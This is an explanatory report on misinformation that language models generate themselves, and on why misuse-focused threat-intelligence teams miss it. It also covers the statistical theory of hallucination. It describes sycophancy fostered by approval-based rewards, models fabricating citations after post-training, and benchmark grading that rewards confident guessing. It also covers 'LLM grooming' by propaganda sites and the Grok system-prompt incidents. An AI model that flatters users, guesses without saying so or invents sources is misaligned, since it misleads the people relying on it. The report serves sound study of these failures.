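# Misinformation that comes from language models themselves, and who inside AI companies is responsible for it

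## What counts as misinformation from the model itself

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes mislead users without anyone intending it. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reproduces a small example from 5 December 2023. Someone asked Microsoft's search engine Bing, which by then used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to write answers, why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson was under indictment. Johnson had never been indicted, but the answer mixed up facts about him and Donald Trump and described a political scandal. It linked to a Financial Times article that was a general piece about the two men's recent troubles.

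It is hard to find a culprit here. The question rested on a false premise but was not a request for a lie. The newspaper had run an ordinary news story. Microsoft and OpenAI had no interest in inventing a criminal case against Johnson, but a trusting reader would still have believed that one existed.

Most of the vocabulary for false information sorts it by intent. In *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan define misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to do harm. Both definitions assume that a person is sharing the information. When a chatbot writes the falsehood, one has to look for intent among the people around the model: the user who typed the request, outsiders who wrote text that the model absorbed or looked up, and the developer who trained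 and configured it. In this report, the result is disinformation if any of them spreads false or misleading content in order to deceive. Model-originated misinformation is false or misleading content that a language model produces without any user, outsider or developer intending to deceive.

Definitions of misinformation vary. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses the term for anything that contradicts the best available evidence, including deliberate lies. Shao treats chatbot errors as a distinct kind of misinformation, partly because remedies such as fact-checking often assume a communicator with intentions, which a chatbot is not.

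Four harms come under this heading, though some fit it better than others. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, as in the Johnson answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Unintended persuasion is a change in people's opinions that ordinary use of an assistant causes without anyone intending it. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of views, ideas or writing across people who use the same or similar models.

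Unintended persuasion and homogenization can happen without a single false sentence. A voter who asks for help thinking through a referendum on rent control might get six accurate points, five of which favor one side. A thousand applicants might ask an assistant to tidy their personal statements and get back clear, truthful statements that are all much alike. "Misinformation" is a loose label for these two harms, kept mainly because, as with the other two, nobody is trying to deceive. The boundary of misinformation is also unclear. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) point out that an answer can create a harmful false belief by leaving something out, and they count it as a special case of misinformation when a model presents a majority opinion as a fact.

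### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and at each stage a different group of people can shape what users later read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Developers first gather and filter an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make a better prediction more likely next time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language and the world but which developers have not yet shaped into an assistant.

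Post-training does that shaping. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, the company rates the responses, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which score whether a response is correct, helpful, and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.

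The relative weight of those signals strongly affects which answers training favors. Suppose, with invented scores, that a blunt draft answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a pleasing one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer adds the scores up and gives accuracy four fifths of the weight, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the pleasing answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward more answers like it. Real systems are far more complicated, but this example shows how a developer can end up with a flattering model without anyone having written an instruction to flatter.

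For mathematics and computer code, developers can often use a program to check whether an answer is right and reward the model accordingly. No such program exists for marriage advice or a summary of a political dispute, so the rewards depend more on human judgments or substitutes for them.

Developers then build the trained model into a product. They add a chat interface, filters and often web search, which supplied the article in the Johnson exchange. They usually also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The product keeps changing after release. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

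### Where the risk taxonomies put these harms

Researchers separated the model's own errors from misuse before ChatGPT existed. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks from language models into six areas, including "Misinformation Harms" and "Malicious Uses". Malicious uses involve users or product developers who try to do harm with a model, for instance by making disinformation campaigns cheaper. Misinformation harms can occur without anyone intending harm, and they stem in part from training methods that are poorly suited to distinguishing true statements from false ones. As an example, the researchers imagined a user who asks how traffic rules differ between Britain and India and is wrongly told that the British drive on the right. In a later version of the taxonomy, quoted in *The AI risk repository* (2024), these outputs arise "without malicious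 intent of the user".

Weidinger and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more and so suffer more when it fails. If so, better models do not necessarily cause less harm, and an error rate alone is a poor measure of the problem.

The taxonomy is less helpful on the other three harms. Sycophancy is not among its 21 risks, though it does remark that a model can make someone more confident in an opinion they already held without good grounds. Persuasion appears mostly in a separate area on human-computer interaction, as a risk that conversation creates new ways to exploit a user's trust. Homogenization is discussed in scattered passages on majority views and social norms.

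*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a classification that suits homogenization better. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories consider only the last step before the harm, and they added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the environment in which people act. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The interlocking timetables forced states to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one reading, which historians dispute, this helped bring on the war and widen it, even though the trains ran exactly as planned.

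They also suggest telling the categories apart by asking whose behavior would have to change. Preventing misuse would require a change in a malicious individual, and preventing an accident would require one in a careless engineer. With a structural risk, changing any one agent's behavior would leave the danger about the same. By that test, a hallucination is an accident and homogenization is mostly structural, since it can happen even when no single answer has anything wrong with it. The fit is imperfect because, when very many people use a handful of assistants, one developer's choices can change the whole structure, unlike with the railway timetables of 1914.

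Sycophancy falls between the two. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car that commentators first blamed on bad machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The crash was an accident, but commercial pressure contributed to it. A model that flatters users because its developer rewarded their approval could have a similar history.

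Current practice keeps roughly the same divisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, fabricated information and misleading advice under malfunctions, and the effects of reliance on AI on people's capacity to think and choose for themselves under systemic risks. An assistant that shifts its users' opinions with nobody directing it has no obvious place, because the chapter on influence presupposes a manipulator and the chapter on autonomy is largely about weakened critical thinking, over-trust and companion apps. This may be only a problem of classification, but it becomes a practical one if companies assign work along the same lines.

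### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, worry less about blunders like the Johnson indictment than about errors too small for most readers to notice. They call this problem "careless speech", or speech that lacks appropriate care for truth. To count as careless speech, a text must respond to a prompt that calls for facts, be something an average user could reasonably take as true, and have at least one of the defects they list. These include factual errors and inventions, as well as drawing on a single school of thought, omitting vital context, giving no sign of uncertainty, citing nothing, citing sources that do not support the claim, and summarizing a source wrongly.

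The definition of careless speech does not depend on intent to misinform. Wachter and colleagues attribute the carelessness to providers' decisions rather than to the model, since they regard care as something only humans can show or fail to show. On this point they also disagree with people who call chatbot output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who wants only to convince and is indifferent to the truth. Companies do train their models toward accuracy to some extent, but as one aim among several, alongside helpfulness, profitability and customer adoption.

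A careless answer can harm an individual reader by giving them a false belief. Over time, widely repeated accounts also crowd out less common ones, and the range narrows further as new models train on text that older models wrote. This can happen without political intent, because a system that favors frequent strings of text will favor majority accounts. Unlike "misinformation," the concept therefore covers both hallucination and homogenization.

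The label "careless speech" may be too broad. A good encyclopedia entry without footnotes would have one of the listed defects, and so would most of what a competent doctor tells a patient in ten minutes. Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given output counts. If almost every answer is careless in some respect, the label gives a developer little guidance about what to fix first. Their claim that careless speech follows inevitably from the design of these models also rests on illustrations from 2023, including a pirate-style biography in which ChatGPT 3.5 got a co-author's birthplace wrong. Models have improved a good deal since, although Shao, writing in August 2025, still found their reliability uneven across tasks. Whatever the error rate, a company can be responsible for harm that results from its choices even if nobody there wanted it,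 and Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on that basis.

### Cases at the boundary

If a user asks an assistant for a fake news report about a poisoned reservoir and then posts it to deceive people, this is disinformation and a case of misuse, even though the model wrote every word. Companies employ threat-intelligence teams largely to identify and disrupt users like this. A novelist could make the same request without deceiving anyone, so it is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether a case is misuse.

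It is less clear whether a falsehood counts as the model's own when someone outside the conversation planted it. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. This tactic, known as "LLM grooming", would fill the web with falsehoods that models then absorb in training or find through search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

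*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much lower figure. Working from Manchester and Bern on one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, with repeats, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 of them (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, and the researchers blame these "data voids" more than manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

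Thirteen prompts are too few to establish how often this happens. The two explanations are also largely compatible, since anyone trying to plant a falsehood in a chatbot would have the best chance on a topic nobody else had written about. The study does weaken the claim that models have absorbed propaganda on every topic.

The definition depends on whether an outsider intended to deceive, so a Pravda story repeated in a chatbot's answer is disinformation that the model has passed on. Shao describes a different kind of case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. The product fails in much the same way in both cases, by taking a bad page at face value. But only the bee error counts as model-originated misinformation, because the joke's writer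 presumably meant to amuse, which leaves no outside deceiver for an investigator to find.

In the last kind of case, the intent comes from someone inside the company. In February 2025 users discovered that the system prompt of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing a specific response on a political topic. In both incidents someone at the developer slanted the answers on purpose, even if the company disowned it, so neither counts as model-originated. A third incident, in July, is harder to classify. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including praise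 of Hitler, after xAI had given it instructions that encouraged politically incorrect claims. As far as anyone knows, nobody had asked for those specific remarks, so this incident is closer to an accident, though a foreseeable one.

With the deceivers set aside, the four harms still differ in how likely anyone is to notice them.

| Harm | Who intends it | Does one conversation reveal it? | Would the user complain? |
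|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nobody | Usually, if someone checks the answer against a good source | Yes, on finding out |
| Sycophancy | Nobody, though a developer may reward it by accident | Sometimes; gross flattery shows, but a mild tilt shows only when users with opposite views ask the same thing | Seldom; people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its full release seemed to like it |
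| Unintended persuasion | Nobody | No; it takes a measure of opinions before and after, and a comparison group | Unlikely; it can feel like making up one's own mind |
| Homogenization | Nobody | No; it shows only across many people's views or writing | No; each person may be happy with the result |

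## How enforcement teams find adversaries, and what they miss

Threat-intelligence teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have well-practiced methods for catching people who use their companies' models to deceive, and they publish reports on what they find. Much of this work concerns influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Some of the investigators learned these methods on social media. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator at OpenAI, for example, previously led threat intelligence at Meta. The methods are suited to catching people who have something to hide.

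### From a lead to a published report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page on how its team works, lists four sources of leads for investigations: automated detection tools, the company's own enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public material. Tips from outsiders can be important. One from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner helped the company find an account producing pro-Russian radio news in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan operator ordering political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

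Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people. A regular pattern of behavior can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program named "fake_news_3.py" that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Shared infrastructure can also reveal a connection. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms, but Anthropic traced them to one account because they all used the same hosting setup.

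Identifying the people involved is harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who claimed to represent a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the Simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. Other users disclose what they do, such as one in a Cambodian romance-scam network who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

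Enforcement teams often can't fully identify who is behind an operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose users asked about protests and police incidents in China and spoke of running a "water army" of online commenters. OpenAI concluded that they were likely serving the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution they worked for. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Nimmo warned against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests. A Russian operation known as Stop News pushed Kremlin themes but also promoted unlicensed online gambling, which looked to Nimmo more like the work of a PR firm with several clients.

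The company then bans the accounts, though this may only push the operation to another company's models. Nimmo described an operation that OpenAI banned in 2024. Its social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks, then started posting again without OpenAI's models. Some months later, Anthropic reported catching the same operation on its own service. Partly for this reason, companies share "indicators" such as domain names, server addresses and social media handles. They also publish their findings and use them to adjust their classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious conversations or accounts.

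Most reports on influence operations end by estimating reach on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. In Category One, the material stayed in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appeared on several platforms, but real audiences did not pick it up. In Category Three, it appeared on several platforms and there is some sign that real audiences picked it up. In Category Four, it reached mainstream media.

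Many published cases score low, but some do not. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America that the company nicknamed "Dark Clark". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

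### Actor, behavior and content

Much of this practice follows a scheme for social media that Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, set out in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). The paper separates three things that can make a campaign deceptive. Manipulative actors take part "knowingly and with clear intent" and conceal who they are. Deceptive behavior covers techniques, such as automated accounts and paid commenters, that make a few people look like many. Harmful content is the material itself, such as a doctored video or a false cure.

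François observed that the American public worried mostly about actors, technology companies about behavior, and governments about content. Content is the easiest for an outsider to see but the hardest to regulate without restricting lawful speech. Companies settled on behavior partly because it let them avoid deciding what people may say. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting against fake accounts and coordination, not the content of the posts.

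The scheme has influenced the way many of the biggest technology companies tackle disinformation, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*. OpenAI's February report uses it by name and offers some evidence for it. One Russian-linked network used AI to generate posts in a single batch, and some drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text.

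François wrote about platforms that carry other people's messages. The company might have weak rules or a recommendation system that manipulators could game, but somebody else was the speaker. A chatbot's false answer is content in François's sense, and may be harmful, but it can reach a reader without a manipulative actor or deceptive behavior behind it.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute shows how much investigators can establish from evidence about actors and their behavior. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation started with AI-generated social media posts promoting the institute and its "sovereignty index", which rated Russia generously and marked down Western countries. The institute was a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel.

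OpenAI traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. Their users wrote prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. One user also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian. These requests connected the institute's publicity to a wider set of outlets.

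The institute's website supplied more clues, although its articles did not come from ChatGPT. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so a machine had probably translated the article from one of them. OpenAI also checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Kate Hooper had co-written one of these, on migration, but the institute credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used Howell's photograph.

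OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It named no organization and did not say that the Russian state was responsible. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not work out how they were connected to the operators.

The company banned the accounts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the company also passed information to Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the Council's experts had appeared on the institute's roster without their knowledge. The institute replied with an unsigned statement that disputed press coverage of the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. Its website was still live and publishing when Brandt wrote, because a ban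 from ChatGPT does not remove content from the internet.

Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more followers, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

Outsiders can check the copied articles, but only OpenAI can see the prompts and account records, so outsiders must largely trust its claim about Russia. The evidence of deception is strong even without that claim, because the site put real people's names on work they had not written. Exposing the site depended little on finding false statements, and much of the stolen scholarship may have been accurate. Investigators who look at actors and behavior can expose a deceptive operation even when its articles are true, but this focus gives them no reason to look at an honest user who has received a false answer.

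### What the companies report

Other companies' reports are broader but deal with the same kind of subject. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, the illicit use of a model's outputs to train a rival). Its nine influence cases include an Emirati operation that ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and a Malaysian election platform with about a thousand fake accounts.

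Google's May 2026 threat report is mostly about hacking. A short section on information operations describes people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia who used AI for research, writing and translation. Google had not found the resulting text in circulation and saw no breakthrough in what these campaigns could do.

Anthropic's seven areas and the seven cases in OpenAI's February report all involve deliberate misuse. These documents don't cover every case. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, and companies have their own interests in what they publish. OpenAI devoted its June report to two Chinese campaigns that it rated Category One. One attacked American data centers, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Still, the choice of subjects reflects the teams' job, which is to find people who abuse the product.

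### An honest user's wrong answer

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long her landlord has to return her deposit. The assistant gives the wrong number of days and cites a regulation that does not exist. She believes the answer and shares it in a neighbors' group chat.

It is hard to see how an enforcement team would find out that a model gave a woman a wrong answer about a deposit. Anthropic's systems have learned to detect the signals left by planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing propaganda, but her question leaves none of them. Meta's investigators look for fake accounts, and her account is real. She will not complain about a mistake she has not noticed.

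A housing charity might eventually spot the false rule and alert the company. Investigators would then look for connected accounts, and might find thousands of people who had received the same answer. These people would have asked the same model the same question, but would have no servers, scripts or managers in common. Near-identical articles that appeared within three minutes of each other helped expose LKM's network, but strangers who paste from the same assistant can also produce near-identical text, which could mislead an investigator.

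Attribution would lead to a tenant writing in her own language from her own home, but the false rule came from the model, whose owner is already known.

The enforcement team also has nobody to ban, because usage policies govern what users do and asking an honest question violates none of them. Closing the tenant's account would punish the person who was misled, while the model would keep giving other users the same answer. The company would also have no hostile domains or server addresses to share with other developers, although it could warn them about the false rule.

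The Breakout Scale, the usual measure of reach, tracks content as it moves between platforms and out to real audiences. It would miss the false rule if 50,000 tenants each read it in a private chat, even though that is more people than many of the operations in these reports can be shown to have reached.

One part of the routine still applies, because the tenant needs the model corrected and Nimmo says that OpenAI uses what it learns from investigations when it trains its models. But someone has to find the error first, and the earlier steps would not have found it.

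Sycophancy and unintended persuasion pose the same difficulty, because the user being flattered or persuaded is also honest. The gap matters more for persuasion because OpenAI decided in 2025 to address it mainly through usage policies and misuse investigations. Falsehoods that outsiders plant for chatbots to repeat are a partial exception. Investigators can trace a network of propaganda websites much as they traced LKM's, even though the user who gets the false answer has done nothing suspicious.

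### Counting by account

Investigators tend to organize their evidence by account. Anthropic, for example, based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned and prepared a summary for each. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why this approach works well against hostile users but badly for errors that come from the model.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, about 8%, so a reviewer who opened flagged conversations at random would find nothing wrong in about eleven out of twelve.

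Grouping the flags by account helps distinguish hostile users from ordinary ones. If a hostile user has 200 conversations and half are bad, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags one good one, for 91 flags in total. An ordinary user with 200 good conversations gets about two. If the team reviews only accounts with at least 20 flags, it would find the hostile user and almost never review the ordinary one.

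A hostile user can respond by spreading the work across many accounts. If those 200 conversations were split among 29 accounts, the number the Bangladeshi operator used, each account would have about seven conversations and three flags. About a third of ordinary users with 200 conversations would have that many flags by chance. Each account's share of flagged conversations would still look odd, but its raw count would not. This is one reason investigators put so much effort into linking accounts. Linking all 29 would bring the count back to 91 flags.

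If the bad conversations are the model's own errors, spread evenly over all users, an account with 200 conversations contains 0.2 bad ones on average, and about four in five such accounts contain none. The expected number of flags per account rises from 2.0 to just under 2.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Linking accounts does not help, because no particular set of accounts is responsible.

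The errors may still cluster by model version. Suppose a new version gets deposit rules wrong in 5% of conversations about them, up from 0.1% with the old version. Among 10,000 such conversations, flags would rise from about 109 to 545, even if every conversation came from a different account.

| Group | Conversations | Bad | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
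| Hostile account | 200 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| Ordinary account, no model errors | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary account, model errors spread evenly | 200 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Deposit questions, old model | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Deposit questions, new model | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 95 | 545 |

To find the problem, the company would have to group conversations by model version, topic or type of prompt, and it would have to choose the right topic. If it grouped the deposit questions with a million conversations about law in general, the same burst of errors would raise the number of flags by only about 4%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

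The example overstates the classifier's performance in two ways. Real false alarms are not spread evenly across users, since a novelist who writes about propagandists, or a researcher who studies them, may set off dozens. More seriously, 90% is optimistic for factual errors. A classifier can recognize a request for 50 tweets that should look like spontaneous opinion from the text alone, but it can't tell a wrong deadline from a right one unless it has some way to check the law.

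### What these teams could contribute

It would be unfair to blame the investigators for this, because companies set up these teams to find hostile users, and their methods suit that job. AI companies can also act earlier than social media platforms, because they may see an operation while the operators are still writing the material. LKM's network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages when Anthropic stopped it, and few real people seem to have read them. Nobody can say how much the ban contributed to that, since many influence operations fail to find an audience anyway. Even so, it would be a mistake for companies to give up this work to look for wrong answers about deposits.

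The case for investigating actors may be getting stronger as campaigns use AI for more than writing posts. OpenAI mostly saw the Dark Clark operators writing internal reports for an unknown superior. Their front organization, a supposed research center, published what appeared to be largely original work by local employees. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees did not seem to know they were working for Russians. A search for false AI-written text would have missed much of that operation.

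These teams could also use some of their tools and processes to find and fix models' factual errors. They can run classifiers over live conversations, which no outside researcher can do. François pointed out in 2019 that platforms knew far more about deceptive behavior than anyone studying them from outside, and AI companies have a similar advantage with their models' mistakes. The teams also have an established way to act on what they find. Google says it uses what it learns from countering malicious activity to change both its classifiers and its models, and the same process could be used for factual errors.

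Enforcement methods would not transfer easily to ordinary errors. Reading a suspected propagandist's conversations is easier to justify than reading a tenant's, so a search for such errors would need methods that protect users' privacy. Companies already use some of these to study conversations in bulk. The search would also need different expertise. Nimmo speaks Russian and is good at spotting a certain kind of fake profile picture, but those skills wouldn't help him check answers about landlord and tenant law. The classifiers would need new training on examples already checked against a reliable source, because an account's history doesn't show whether an answer is true.

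## False statements: where they come from and how they spread

A model can give a tenant the wrong deadline even if every deadline in its training text was right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training would produce some false statements even from an error-free corpus, and that the problem persists because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

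In a small example from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The theory connects writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write. A statement is accepted as valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of plausible errors, and rejected otherwise. This method is then tested on a mix of statements, half of them valid and drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of them errors picked at random.

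Sometimes the judge accepts an error. The model must then give that error more than the threshold probability, so it will sometimes write it. At other times the judge rejects a valid statement, because the model gives it too little probability. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and since plausible errors usually far outnumber valid statements, most of it goes to errors. Either way, bad judging means false writing, and Kalai and colleagues prove that

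$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err<sub>judge</sub> is the share of test items the judge gets wrong, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors. The factor of two comes from the test, where valid statements and errors each carry half the weight. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often statements above the threshold appear in the training text and in the model's output. Ordinary pre-training pushes δ toward zero, because scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions whenever there is a gap.

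Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone it has never read about, and it gives each day a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold, which is 1/364 because 364 days are wrong, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half the test wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

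Birthdays are "arbitrary facts", meaning that no pattern lets anyone work out a date they have not read. How often a model gets them wrong depends on how often people ask about someone missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the text. If a person's birthday is mentioned only once, that person would be new to someone who had read all the other birthday mentions. The share of mentions that are one-offs therefore estimates the chance that the next person to come up will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which left out users' prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

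The guarantee weakens for small collections of facts. For a perfectly calibrated model, a 20% share of one-offs guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million.

Some errors come from how models process text rather than from missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, though post-training reduces some of these, such as popular conspiracy theories.

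### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the industry's tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing then averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model scores better by abstaining.

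The researchers want the big benchmarks to state such penalties in the question itself. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that guessing raises the expected score exactly when confidence exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (The paper misprints it as two.) The researchers doubt that more specialized hallucination tests would help much, because a developer that cares about leaderboards would still lose points on the main benchmarks whenever its model honestly answered "I don't know".

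### Objections and other causes

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers base models, while people mostly use post-trained ones. A system that answered only from a database of checked answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The theorem's bound rules out such behavior only in a calibrated model, and post-training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4.

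The argument about one-off facts explains little about the deposit mistake, because deposit rules aren't arbitrary in the way birthdays are. They appear on many websites, and a model may have read the right number dozens of times alongside the numbers for other places and earlier years. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper that refines the 2023 result, also points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, although a further assumption about probabilities removes the problem.

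The argument about grading is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but they do not measure how much of today's hallucination results from such scoring. Developers train on their own reward signals, which may differ from the public benchmarks. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effects of incentives and ignorance by using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models, some only pre-trained (base models) and some also post-trained. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. When asked for sources, post-trained models fabricated much more, while base models fabricated slightly less.

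That seems to implicate post-training, but Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and it wasn't. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may just be supplying the references users ask for. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion weights, so the rates don't apply to the leading assistants.

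A model with web search can look up a deadline instead of relying on memory, but it can also choose an unreliable page or misread a reliable one. *New sources of inaccuracy?* compares the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a falsehood reaches the user when the holes line up, such as when a gap in the training data is followed by a search that returns conflicting sources. Naboulsi cites earlier error rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that searched a case-law database before answering.

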